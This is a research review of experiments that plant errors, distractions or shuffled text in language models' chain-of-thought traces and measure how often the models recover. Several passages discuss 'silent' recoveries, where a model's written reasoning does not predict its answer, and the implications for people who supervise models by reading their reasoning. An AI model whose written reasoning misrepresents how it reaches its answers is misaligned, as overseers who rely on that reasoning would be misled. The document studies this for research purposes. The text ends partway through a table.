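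Only the last of these is clearly unfaithful in the usual sense, and readers often can't distinguish it from the typo case using the text alone. The amount of hidden work also matters, since taking "5 tons" from the question again hides almost nothing, while skipping three calculations hides a lot. Copying errors are the easiest to repair, yet GPT-4 recovered from them "unfaithfully" in 27–37% of cases. The experimenter also wrote the error, so the model never gave 94 as its own result.

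Some evidence suggests that the typo explanation is possible. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes on three-digit additions. The probes could recover the correct sum from a model's internal vectors even when the model wrote a wrong one. A model could therefore have 84 available internally when it writes 94.

But a model doesn't necessarily use such information. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that a probe could distinguish correct traces from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.95. When the models rated their confidence out of 5, they averaged 4.55 for wrong traces and 4.87 for correct ones. Four methods of using the internal signal to fix the errors all failed.

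Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report the most striking silent recoveries in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They placed an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of a reasoning model's trace. In one example, the trace carried the error through to a conclusion of $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. With three DeepSeek-R1 models, 55% to 78% of attempts on the altered GSM8K problems had a wrong trace and a correct answer. Explicit corrections made up less than 6%.

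Phan and colleagues attribute this to a hidden ability to detect errors, and they tested two other explanations. The models might have memorized the answers, so the researchers wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K. The models might also have ignored the trace and solved the problem again in the final answer, so the researchers hid the question in one test and made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above" in another. The effect persisted in all three tests.

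These tests make memorization unlikely, but the model could still have re-derived the answer. A trace for a word problem usually repeats the numbers in the question, so a model can solve the problem without seeing the question. A required opening phrase doesn't prevent it from recalculating either. If the $18 came from a fresh calculation in the final answer, the model didn't need to detect the error.

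Silent recovery matters for supervision because it shows that a model's written reasoning is not always enough to predict its answer. A person who reads 94 in the solution and does the remaining arithmetic will expect 17 pens each, but the model answers 15. This doesn't show that the model was concealing anything, or that its reasoning would be just as incomplete if nobody had altered it.

### Newer models and longer openings

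*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to seven open-weight models and harder problems. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then introduced an error, such as by moving a decimal point, swapping an operator or changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5", and the original model finished the solution. In a second version, all seven models continued the same altered openings, which another model had written.

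The table gives the percentage of problems solved. "Unaltered" means that the model solved the problem in the normal way.

| Model | GSM8K, unaltered | GSM8K, own opening altered | GSM8K, other model's opening altered | MATH-500, unaltered | MATH-500, own opening altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
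| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

The three smallest models lost about 78 percentage points on GSM8K, whereas R1, a reasoning model, lost 7. Models without reasoning training also sometimes corrected themselves explicitly. In one solution, an employee's overtime rate had changed from 1.2 to 1.5 times normal pay, which gave $15 an hour. Llama 3.3 70B then wrote that the rate in the problem was 1.2 and changed the result to $12.

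QwQ, the other reasoning model, recovered far more often when continuing its own opening. Silver and colleagues read its continuations and concluded that it started checking its work only if the opening was in its usual style. The source of the surrounding text can therefore greatly affect recovery. An edit is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. Silver and colleagues call the altered openings on-policy when the model wrote the original, but they acknowledge that the errors themselves were probably off-policy, which may have made them easier to notice.

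### Why similar experiments disagree

Gemma 2 27B solved only 12.1% of the GSM8K problems when the opening of its own solution contained an error. When Jia and Mu ran a similar experiment on GSM8K, the smaller Gemma 2 9B followed the planted error in only 3.9% of its continuations. Their choice to start from problems the 9B model had already solved can't explain such a large difference, because Gemma 2 27B normally solves 90.8%.

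The kind of edit probably explains much of the difference. Jia and Mu changed a number or an operator in one step. If 14 × 6 = 84 becomes 14 − 6 = 84, the correct result remains, and the model can continue from 84. Changing "60% of" to "60% more than", however, alters the method. Yee and colleagues avoided this difficulty by checking each stimulus. Their recovery rates for small errors on GSM8K, 32–79%, fall between the two.

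Jia and Mu emphasize task difficulty. When they inserted false statements in words, such as a confident claim that a wrong answer is correct, Gemma followed 6.5% of them on GSM8K, about 22% on the exam questions of MMLU and 41% on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. On multi-step arithmetic, one of the BBH tasks, 64.5% of continuations followed changed numbers or operators. They conclude from a statistical analysis of all the results that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of edit for 0.8%.

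The second figure seems too low. On the same multi-step arithmetic task, Gemma followed at most about 24% of the false statements, so the type of edit made a large difference there. Their method also enters the factors one after another, which can credit the first factor with effects that the two share. Silver and colleagues' results don't fit a simple effect of difficulty either. Command R7B kept 31% of its normal accuracy on MATH-500's competition problems but only 12% on GSM8K, possibly because 100 tokens cover less of a long solution and leave more room to repair the damage.

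### A wrong step does more harm than a missing one

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, compared five kinds of damage in 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They gave each model the first few steps of a reference solution to a GSM8K problem and asked it to finish the solution, once with the correct steps and once with altered ones. They used 100 problems for each kind of damage, so one percentage point is one problem.

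| Change to the opening | Average drop in accuracy (points) | Largest drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| An equation has a wrong result | 18.0 | 58 |
| A correct result appears in another unit | 8.6 | 33 |
| A false equation, attributed to the problem's author, follows the correct one | 2.8 | 17 |
| Steps are missing and the text asks for the answer | 2.2 | 15 |
| Irrelevant remarks appear between correct steps | 0.4 | 6 |

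For wrong results, the drop ranged from 58 points in Ministral 3B to 3 points in Qwen3 235B, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no drop. The unit results are harder to interpret because a question may ask only how long something takes, so an answer in seconds can be right even if the reference answer is in minutes.

A false equation did much less harm when the correct one was still in the text, which again suggests that models take results from the text that remains. The false equation could still lead a model to a wrong answer even if the model didn't adopt it. One problem asks how many squats a person will do if the number rises by 5 each day. Given a remark that the author thinks 40 + 5 = 4, Ministral 8B treated the daily increase as growing and answered 60 instead of 45.

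Gemma 3 4B lost 56 points when a result was wrong and none when steps were missing. Llama 3.1 8B lost 35 points with a wrong result and 3 with missing steps. These models could evidently work out many missing results, but they tended to use a wrong result if it was already in the text. Most of the models could also write more before answering. Claude Haiku 4.5 once reconstructed the missing steps even though the text already ended with "Therefore, the answer is:". This suggests memory use when a result is available and scratchpad use when it is not. The comparison is somewhat rough because the two tests used different random samples of problems.

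The continuations again ranged from carrying the error forward to explicitly correcting it. One altered solution contained 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash identified the 89 as a typo and used 33. Mistral Large began with a proposal to "correct any mistakes" and recalculated the result as 33. Yee and colleagues would label both recoveries faithful, although Mistral Large did not identify which number was wrong.

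### Whose mistake is it?

In *Fragile Thoughts*, the model completes a solution it was given. Gemini, for example, referred to "the partial solution" as if someone else had written it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) suggests that being given the solution makes recovery easier. In one example, a model receives the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" with the wrong answer 3. The model corrects the 3 when it is in the user's message, but when it is in the model's own reply, the model ends the reply without correcting it.

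According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), the rate of this failure averages 64.5% across 14 open models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduces the rate by 89.3%, so these models could fix many of the errors but usually didn't start checking on their own. This may be another reason Aravindan and Kejriwal found smaller drops than Silver and colleagues, who presented the altered text as part of the model's own reply. The two studies also used different models and edits, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

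### Mistakes that models make unprompted

Experiments with planted errors matter more because models also silently repair their own mistakes. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for such repairs, which they call restoration errors, in unaltered solutions by five models without reasoning training. In a problem about the number of bananas on a tree, GPT-4o used y for the number in a basket and wrote the impossible equation y = 2 × y. Two steps later it wrote y = 2 × 70 = 140 without comment, and it reached the correct answer of 310.

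The abstract of the paper's ICLR 2025 workshop version includes restoration errors among the main topics. By June 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues had moved them to an appendix titled "Negative Results for Restoration Errors", and they remain in an appendix in the later version. Their stated reason is that the cases were probably due to contamination, meaning that the models had seen the problems and their answers during training. A model could then give a remembered answer, such as 310, even if its equations didn't lead to it.

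Restoration errors were rare in any case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers used to examine the steps, flagged them in 0–0.12% of correct solutions on GSM8K, 0.44–2.07% on the MATH collection of competition problems and 0.22–2.14% on math and physics questions from MMLU. Some of the flagged steps were hardly errors. In one problem, a person has to stand beyond the reach of a dragon's flames, and Claude flagged the statement that she should be at least 1 foot beyond it.

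The evidence for contamination is also weak, consisting mainly of two examples in which Gemini 2.0 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet recalled details of Putnam mathematics competition problems. Neither model was among the five tested, and the Putnam problems were not in the collections searched. Contamination isn't needed to explain the banana solution either, because GPT-4o could have gone back to the question, in which Raj has twice as many bananas left as the 70 he ate. Arcuschin and colleagues think a better search might find real cases.

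Phan and colleagues also checked unaltered traces from their reasoning models. On GSM8K, only 0.2–1.9% of attempts had a wrong trace and a correct answer, because most traces were correct. Among the wrong traces, about 5–11% led to a correct answer, far below the 55–78% they found for planted errors in the DeepSeek models. They conclude that, on natural traces, the models hardly use their ability to detect errors.

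At least part of the difference has a simpler explanation. Models make their own mistakes mainly on problems they find hard or have misunderstood, and solving such a problem again will often produce the same mistake. Experimenters usually insert an error such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the solution of a problem that the model can otherwise solve. A high rate of recovery from planted errors is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model will correct its own errors.

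## Damage partway through a long reasoning trace

In short worked solutions, models often carried a planted error forward. Reasoning models write much longer traces, in which they check results and change approach, so they have more chances to recover. Von Recum and colleagues found that these models almost always recover. Other researchers planted text in the traces of the same or similar models and saw accuracy collapse. Most of the disagreement seems to come from how much of the model's own reasoning the experimenters left in place, how much text they planted, and whether that text contained an answer.

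### Seven alterations at five points

Von Recum and colleagues collected 600 competition math problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems that all their models had solved. They report results for five models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, plus QwQ-32B, EXAONE-Deep-32B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and a small Nemotron model. They split each correct trace into steps at blank lines and cut it at the step nearest to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length. They then altered the text at the cut, discarded everything after it and had the same model continue.

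One problem asks for a two-digit number. Putting a 5 in front of it gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The answer is 64, because 564 = 9 × 64 − 12. The seven alterations for this problem look like this:

| Alteration | Example |
|---|---|
| Another model adds a correct step | The new number is 500 + 10a + b |
| Another model rewrites the whole trace so far | The same content in a more formal style |
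| Random characters make the last step unreadable | Letters and symbols scattered through each word |
| A Wikipedia paragraph replaces the last step | A passage on slavery and the US Constitution |
| Another model adds a wrong step | A faulty equation or inference |
| Another model adds an invented fact | Nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front |
| One sentence of unrelated reasoning replaces the last step | A plan to consider how bias enters machine learning models |

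Each model continued each altered trace eight times. The main measure, majority robustness, counts a trace as recovered if more than half of its continuations reach the correct answer. With K correct continuations out of N, the condition is

$$K \ge \lfloor N/2 \rfloor + 1$$

which is five out of eight here. The measure filters out occasional bad luck, but it can also hide failures, since a model that was wrong three times out of eight on every problem would get a perfect score. Von Recum and colleagues therefore also checked how often all eight continuations were correct, and found the same pattern. In total they sampled about 2.9 million continuations.

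### Nearly complete recovery

The next table gives recovery scores on the math problems for five of the nine models. A score of 100 means complete recovery, and the percentages in the headings are the positions of the cut.

| Model | Correct step, 10% | Wrong step, 10% | Unrelated sentence, 10% | Unrelated sentence, 90% | Wikipedia, 10% | Wikipedia, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 87.4 | 73.0 | 83.1 |
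| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.0 | 98.8 | 91.8 | 98.8 | 98.0 | 99.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 91.9 | 93.8 | 92.9 | 93.4 | 89.3 | 89.9 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6 | 99.3 | 48.7 | 80.4 | 93.2 | 95.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4 | 99.4 | 96.6 | 87.7 | 84.7 | 76.5 |

The column for correct steps is a control, because the cut is in the same place and another model also wrote the added text. Adding a wrong step instead of a correct one lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 points in any of the nine models. This effect is much smaller than the one for short solutions, where a wrong number could eliminate most of a small model's accuracy.

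But some of the wrong steps may have been harmless. The paper's printed example of a wrong step is that 500 plus the original number is 12 less than nine times that number, which matches the problem exactly. The invented fact in the table above really is false, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B rejected it ("Wait, no, that's not quite right") and went back to the wording of the problem. Models recovered about as well from invented facts as from wrong steps, so the main result doesn't depend on a few badly made examples.

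Von Recum and colleagues report that early damage does more harm and that larger models are more robust. Both are true on average, but much of the effect of position is unrelated to damage. Between the 10% and 90% cuts, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 81.6 to 93.3 after a wrong step and from 85.1 to 96.2 after a correct one. After an early cut, the model has to rewrite most of the solution, which gives it more chances to make its own mistakes. QwQ-32B even did worse when the Wikipedia paragraph came later. The smallest model was usually the weakest, but a 32-billion-parameter model had the lowest score in the table, recovering less than half the time from a single unrelated sentence.

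Several wrong steps did little more harm to the strongest models than one did. On the logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between one and the next. After five, EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B were still correct 99.1% of the time, down from 99.8% after one. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 45.6%.

### Problems that every model had already solved

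The researchers chose problems that every model had solved so that any failures would come from their alterations. This only partly worked, because a model that solves a problem once may not solve it every time. The smallest model failed about 15% of the time even after an early cut followed by a correct step.

For the larger models, the selection had the opposite effect. A problem that a 1.5-billion-parameter model can solve is probably easy for a 32-billion-parameter model, so losing a step makes little difference. The larger models may even have been able to answer some of the problems without a trace, but we can't tell how many without a measure of question-only accuracy.

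Recovery depended largely on whether the model continuing the trace could finish the problem. The researchers cut traces at 30%, altered them and had a different model continue. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% of the smallest model's traces, compared with 99.3% of its own. The smallest model recovered on 67.1% of QwQ's traces and 65.3% of its own, so starting from a much stronger model's reasoning raised its recovery rate by only 1.8 percentage points. This looks like scratchpad use, since the continuing model does most of the reasoning itself and gains little from what it inherits.

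The results may not apply to problems that a model solves only occasionally, after a long search for the right idea. If an experimenter removes the step containing that idea, the model might not find it again.

### What "wait" contributes

Reasoning models often write something like "Wait, no" or "Let me get back on track" after their reasoning is altered. Von Recum and colleagues had a language model judge whether each of the 20 sentences after an alteration expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. In unaltered traces, 15.3% of sentences did. The share jumped after most alterations, especially irrelevant or misleading ones, and returned to normal within about five sentences. A reasoning model could also write "Wait" after a correct step written by another model, and then confirm that the step was right. The doubt is therefore partly a response to unfamiliar text, not only to errors.

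Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. Only 6.8% of sentences in the paraphrased traces expressed doubt, and the models kept to this style when they continued (7.6%). Paraphrasing was meant to preserve the content, but it reduced accuracy more consistently than any of the other six alterations. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is a central mechanism of recovery and that paraphrasing suppresses it.

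The evidence for this is only suggestive. Paraphrasing changes every sentence of the trace so far, not just the hesitations, whereas the other alterations affect one step. It also loses some content. GPT-5.1 compared samples of original and paraphrased traces and classified 7% of the math pairs and 8% of the logic pairs as not equivalent. Continuations that reached the correct answer contained only slightly more doubt than those that didn't.

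A more direct test added the word "Wait" after the alteration. On the logic problems, when the alteration was an unrelated sentence, this raised majority robustness by 20.5 percentage points at the 10% cut and by 6.7 points at the 90% cut. The gain was at most 3.2 points for every other alteration and below one point for wrong steps, though there was little room for improvement. "Wait" therefore seems to help mainly when the model has to abandon a digression.

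A model can also express doubt about the wrong thing. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, read 30 traces in which a 70-billion-parameter model failed to recover from an irrelevant opening. In 29 of them, the model stopped at least once to reconsider, but only reconsidered details of the irrelevant problem. Ordinary mistakes are also hard to detect from a trace's wording. Yuan and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish correct from incorrect traces using only their surface text, and it reached an AUC of 0.59, close to chance.

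### The cost of recovery

Recovery can require a lot of extra text. Von Recum and colleagues compared the length of each continued trace, excluding the inserted text, with the length of the original. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the traces by an average of more than 200% at every cut. Two models account for much of this increase. The smallest model's traces grew by 665%, and those of Phi-4-reasoning-plus by 625%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus's traces grew by about 400% even after a correct step was inserted, so most of their growth was not caused by damage. The median of the nine models better reflects the typical increase.

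| Alteration | Change in length, median model | Change in length, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step | +6% | +50% |
| Paraphrase | −37% | +28% |
| Random characters | +18% | +86% |
| Wikipedia paragraph | +158% | +229% |
| Wrong step | +16% | +58% |
| Invented fact | +20% | +64% |
| Unrelated sentence | +35% | +96% |

We would expect re-derivation to make continuations longer, but no simple version of it explains how much longer they get. The alterations damage at most one step (except for the paraphrase) and leave everything before it in place. The model has to write the rest of the solution anyway. Because a long trace has many steps, working out only the damaged one again would barely lengthen it.

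If the model instead restarted the problem, the extra length would grow with the position of the cut, from 10% of the original trace for a cut at 10% to 90% for a cut at 90%. The average increase in length after a wrong step rose only from 41% at the first cut to 68% at the last. After a Wikipedia paragraph, it barely changed, from 236% to 239%. These averages include the two unusual models, so they are a rough guide at best.

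After a mistake, models therefore seem to do more than repair one step, but usually less than solve the problem again. They may recheck some undamaged earlier results. The effect of the Wikipedia paragraph is harder to explain, because even the median increase in length, 158%, is more than starting over once would need at any of the cuts. The models can't have spent all the extra text discussing the odd paragraph, because expressions of doubt soon returned to their normal rate. They may have solved the problem repeatedly or drifted off topic, but we can't tell which from length alone.

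Paraphrasing shortened the traces of seven models by 22–62% and more than tripled the length of the other two models' traces. Shorter traces often coincided with lower accuracy, which fits the idea that models need the later text to reach correct answers. It could also mean that the models stopped before checking an answer they would otherwise have corrected.

### When the planted text comes first

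Yang and colleagues put their damage at the very beginning of the trace, so the model had none of its own reasoning to return to. They used five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and repeated some tests on two other model families. The questions covered competition math, science and programming. One asks for p(8), where p is a polynomial of degree 5 with given values at 2 to 7, and the correct answer is 3/56. The planted openings, which the study calls "thoughts", were of four kinds:

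- An uninformative thought contains phrases such as "Let me break this down step by step" but nothing about the problem.
- An irrelevant thought solves a different question, such as one about photosynthesis.
- A misdirecting thought solves a similar question, such as finding p(6) for a polynomial of degree 3.
- An incorrect thought tackles the right question but reaches a wrong answer, such as 1/9.

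The models did worse with every kind of opening. Irrelevant and incorrect thoughts did the most harm, along with complete misdirecting ones. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy. Yet the larger models almost always recognized that an irrelevant thought didn't address the question when the researchers asked them about it. Models can evidently identify bad reasoning when asked and still fail to abandon it when they have to continue from it.

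Surprisingly, larger models were worse at recovering from the first 10% of an irrelevant thought. In one model family, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, and the other two families showed a similar pattern. The difference mostly disappeared with longer irrelevant thoughts. Yang and colleagues found that larger models tended more strongly to continue in line with whatever they were given. In 28 of the 30 failures they read, the 70-billion-parameter model continued with the irrelevant subject.

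They also read 30 successes. In 16, the model noticed that it was working on the wrong question. Five were lucky guesses. In the other nine, the model finished its irrelevant reasoning and then solved the original problem step by step in its reply to the user. These nine cases show that a reasoning model can re-derive an answer after its trace has ended, which might also explain the silent recoveries that Phan and colleagues attributed to hidden error detection.

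Instructing the models to look for mistakes had almost no effect. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the planted thought raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points for incorrect and complete misdirecting thoughts. Even then, the models reached at most about half their normal accuracy.

Von Recum and colleagues object that this design is unrealistic and resembles an attack on the prompt, because it uses none of the model's own reasoning. Li and Goyal (2026), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, use a design partway between the two. They kept the first 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a model's original trace, then inserted the first fifth of a trace that the same model had written for another question. They introduced the inserted text with a phrase of doubt, "Wait. Let me think", to make the change of subject look natural.

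The experiment covered 15 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and used 200 math questions that every model had solved in all eight attempts. After the distraction, the models solved 74.9% of these questions on average. On programming questions selected in the same way, they solved 59.1%. A model's score on ordinary math benchmarks had little relation to how often it recovered. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average score (82.6%) but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time.

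Almost every model did worst when the distraction came at the start. This is odd because models usually begin a trace by restating the question, so a distraction 20% of the way through interrupts more work. Li and Goyal suspected that the restatement was important, so they repeated the test with the first paragraph of the model's own trace left in place. The table shows the percentage of questions that each of five models solved.

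| Model | Distraction at the start | At the start, own first paragraph kept | After 20% | After 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 97.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 98.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.0 | 74.5 | 70.5 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.5 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 82.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 53.0 | 64.5 | 79.5 | 91.0 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 16.5 | 55.0 | 29.0 | 44.0 |

One paragraph more than tripled the recovery rate of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The paragraph typically adds no new information, since the question is still in the prompt, but the models apparently recover more easily when their own reasoning also contains the question. This is a kind of memory use, although the model looks up its task rather than a result.

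The first-paragraph test is clearest at the very start of the trace and harder to interpret at later positions, where the trace should already contain its first paragraph. After 80% of the trace, 11 of the 15 models did worse in this test than in the original one.

### When the planted text contains an answer

A planted answer can mislead a model even when all the working before it is correct. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 to multiply 38,697,082 by 4,133,991, which it did correctly. They changed one digit of the product wherever the trace stated it as a result, so that 159,973,388,714,262 became 159,973,389,714,262. They then asked the question again and included the altered trace in the prompt as the model's "previous thought".

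DeepSeek-R1 worked through the multiplication again until the last step, where it had to add 38,697,082 to 159,973,350,017,180. Both numbers were correct, but the model gave the product planted in the old trace instead of their sum.

Cui and colleagues measured how often this happened with a score for each answer:

$$r = \frac{D_T}{2D_T - D_C}$$

D_T is the number of digits altered, and D_C is the number of those that the model adopted. The score is 0.5 if the model adopts none of them and 1 if it adopts them all. On word problems with one altered digit, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao averaged 1.00, while OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.67 and o3-mini averaged 0.50. These averages come from only six problems, and DeepSeek-R1 stopped without answering on some of them, so the results show that the effect exists but not how common it is.

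The models tended to reason less than they had the first time, sometimes for less than half as long. A real check should take longer, since the model has to solve the problem and then compare the results. Cui and colleagues infer that the models accepted the planted result and verified it only superficially. Models were more likely to detect the error when more digits had changed, just as they were more likely to detect larger errors in short solutions.

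Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, found a similar effect when the planted text was inside the trace. They took the final write-up of a correct solution to a competition problem, removed the sentences that directly stated the answer, and changed the answer by 1 or 10 where it remained in the working. They put this text at the start of a new trace, followed by the word "Alternatively", and let the model continue.

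| Model | Accuracy, unaltered write-up | Accuracy, altered write-up | Tokens written, unaltered | Tokens written, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% | 946 | 1,120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% | 7,930 | 8,087 |

The "first step" in this test is a nearly complete solution, although Liao and colleagues present the result as evidence that a small mistake in the first step of reasoning does great damage. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote only about 170 more tokens when the answer was wrong, very little for a problem of this difficulty, so it usually can't have solved the problem again and must often have taken the answer from the text. This memory use explains both the high accuracy with the correct write-up and the low accuracy with the altered one.

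The same study also tested less complete openings. In traces the models wrote themselves, Liao and colleagues defined the first step as everything before the first "Alternatively", where a model typically changes its approach. They forced R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to answer after this step. If that answer was wrong, the full trace was about 40 percentage points less likely to end in a correct answer than if it was right. Some of this difference must come from harder questions, which produce more wrong first steps and final answers, but it was still 33 to 43 points among questions of roughly similar difficulty.

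They then built a test called LaBoR from 53 competition questions, each paired with a wrong first step written by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They kept only first steps from which both that model and its 14-billion-parameter version had failed to recover. Most of the eight models they tested scored only 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower than when they started from the question alone, a difference of two to six questions. The largest, Qwen3-235B, scored no lower. The models also wrote more when they had to recover. The wrong first steps averaged 1,355 tokens but did far less harm than a finished solution with a slightly wrong answer, although the two tests used different questions and mostly different models.

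### What separates recovery from failure

| Design | Own reasoning before the planted text | Planted text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Recum and colleagues | 10–90% of a correct trace | One step, usually | Mostly above 90% recovery |
| Li and Goyal | 0–80% of a correct trace | A fifth of a trace on another question | 74.9% recovery on average in math |
| Yang and colleagues | None | 10–100% of an unhelpful trace | Accuracy down by as much as 92% |
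| Liao and colleagues, altered answer | None | A nearly complete solution | Accuracy of 28.5% and 37.0% |
| Liao and colleagues, LaBoR | None | A wrong first approach | Accuracy down by 0–11 points |

Who wrote the planted text seems to matter least. When Li and Goyal repeated their test with distractions written by other models, the recovery rates of the 15 models changed by at most 8 points, with no consistent direction. The quality of the text matters more. According to *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025), models did worse on MATH-500 when their traces began with reasoning by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and better when they began with reasoning by a 32-billion-parameter one. Models can therefore build on another model's text as well as be misled by it. The harm from paraphrasing suggests that an unfamiliar style also hurts performance, but the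 effect is small compared with the failures in the table.

The amount of planted text has a larger effect. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 94.1 when von Recum and colleagues inserted one unrelated sentence at the 10% cut. Given a fifth of an unrelated trace, it recovered 21.0% of the time when the text came at the start and 70.5% when it came after 20%. The two tests used different problems, but both used only ones the model could solve. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) also found that accuracy declined in every model tested as a misleading opening got longer. The effect varies by model. When Li and Goyal doubled the length of the distraction at the start, on a set that included harder questions, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B fell from 24.0% to 11.6%, while Qwen3-1.7B stayed at about 59%.

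Early damage is worse when the rest of the trace is sound, because the model has less good reasoning to return to. When the model's own reasoning is going wrong, continuing from a later point is worse. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took traces in which Qwen3-4B failed competition problems, cut them at ten evenly spaced points and had the model continue 16 times from each. In the examples shown, the model often succeeded from the early cuts, but its success rate fell sharply at some point and stayed low. A late cut in a failed trace leaves a lot of bad reasoning in place, much like a long planted thought. Position therefore matters mainly because it determines how much good and bad text the model continues from.

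Obviously irrelevant text can do more harm than a plausible error. Wikipedia paragraphs did more harm than wrong steps in most of the models von Recum tested, and irrelevant openings were among the most damaging edits in Yang's tests. Models do recognize irrelevant text when asked, whereas they have to redo a multiplication to know that its product is wrong. But a wrong step keeps the model on the right problem, where its usual checks can find the mistake. These edits are also off-policy, and models may have little practice at recovering from such text.

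Finally, recovery depends on how reliably the model could have solved the problem without the distraction, since it still has to finish the problem after escaping it. Li and Goyal also tested questions that a model had solved in at least one of eight attempts. R1-Distill-Llama-8B recovered on 30.5% of the questions it had solved once and 70.0% of those it had solved every time. The other models mostly showed the same trend.

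The results for the hardest of these questions also give some evidence that the models used the reasoning from before the distraction. A model that solves a question once in eight attempts should succeed about 12.5% of the time if it starts over. But 14 of the 15 models did better than that after the distraction, and OpenThinker3-1.5B reached 51.4%. The earlier reasoning came from a successful attempt, so the models probably benefited from correct work still in the trace. Some of the longer remaining passages may already have contained the answer, in which case the model only had to copy it.

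## Reading the answer from a finished trace with parts missing

A model that must answer immediately from a finished but damaged trace has almost no room to redo the reasoning. A correct answer then has to come from the surviving text or from a calculation the model can do without writing it out.

Measured accuracy depends heavily on how the experimenter asks for the answer. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo-3.1-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters). Their main problems came from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition whose answers are all whole numbers below 1,000. When they removed the trace and let the models reply freely, DeepSeek still solved 46.3% of the problems and OLMo 28.3%. When they began the reply with "Thus, the answer is", both models scored zero. The free replies evidently contained new reasoning.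 Chen and colleagues therefore used the fixed opening in their other tests, so almost all the accuracy they measured on AIME in those tests must come from the trace.

### Shuffled lines and words

They first changed the order of the text. The table gives accuracy in percent on AIME and on CodeElo, a set of programming problems.

| Trace | AIME, OLMo | AIME, GPT-OSS | AIME, DeepSeek | CodeElo, OLMo | CodeElo, GPT-OSS | CodeElo, DeepSeek |
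|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 78.0 | 91.3 | 88.7 | 55.9 | 50.3 | 63.5 |
| Lines shuffled | 78.0 | 90.9 | 89.7 | 46.3 | 43.4 | 61.0 |
| All words shuffled | 77.7 | 62.2 | 89.7 | 0.3 | 31.1 | 27.2 |
| All tokens shuffled | 1.3 | 3.3 | 16.3 | 12.8 | 27.5 | 20.8 |
| No trace | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 21.8 | 0.0 |

On AIME, shuffling the lines lowered scores by at most 0.4 percentage points. Chen and colleagues write that the loss is below half a point in all three of their domains, but by their own figures OLMo lost 9.6 points on CodeElo and 2.5 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The difference between the domains makes sense if the models are mostly copying, because a model can pick a three-digit number out of shuffled lines but has to put a program together in the right order.

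On AIME, shuffling tokens did far more damage than shuffling words, probably because it breaks words and numbers into fragments. On CodeElo, shuffling words alone removed most of the trace's benefit. A version of OLMo without instruction training did just as well with shuffled AIME traces as the trained version (78.7% and 78.0%), so the ability to use a shuffled trace doesn't depend on learning to reason at length.

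### Hidden letters, numbers and answers

Chen and colleagues then replaced parts of GPT-OSS-120B's AIME traces with black squares. In half of the tests they also removed the question.

| Hidden text | Question shown, lines in order | Question shown, lines shuffled | No question, lines in order | No question, lines shuffled |
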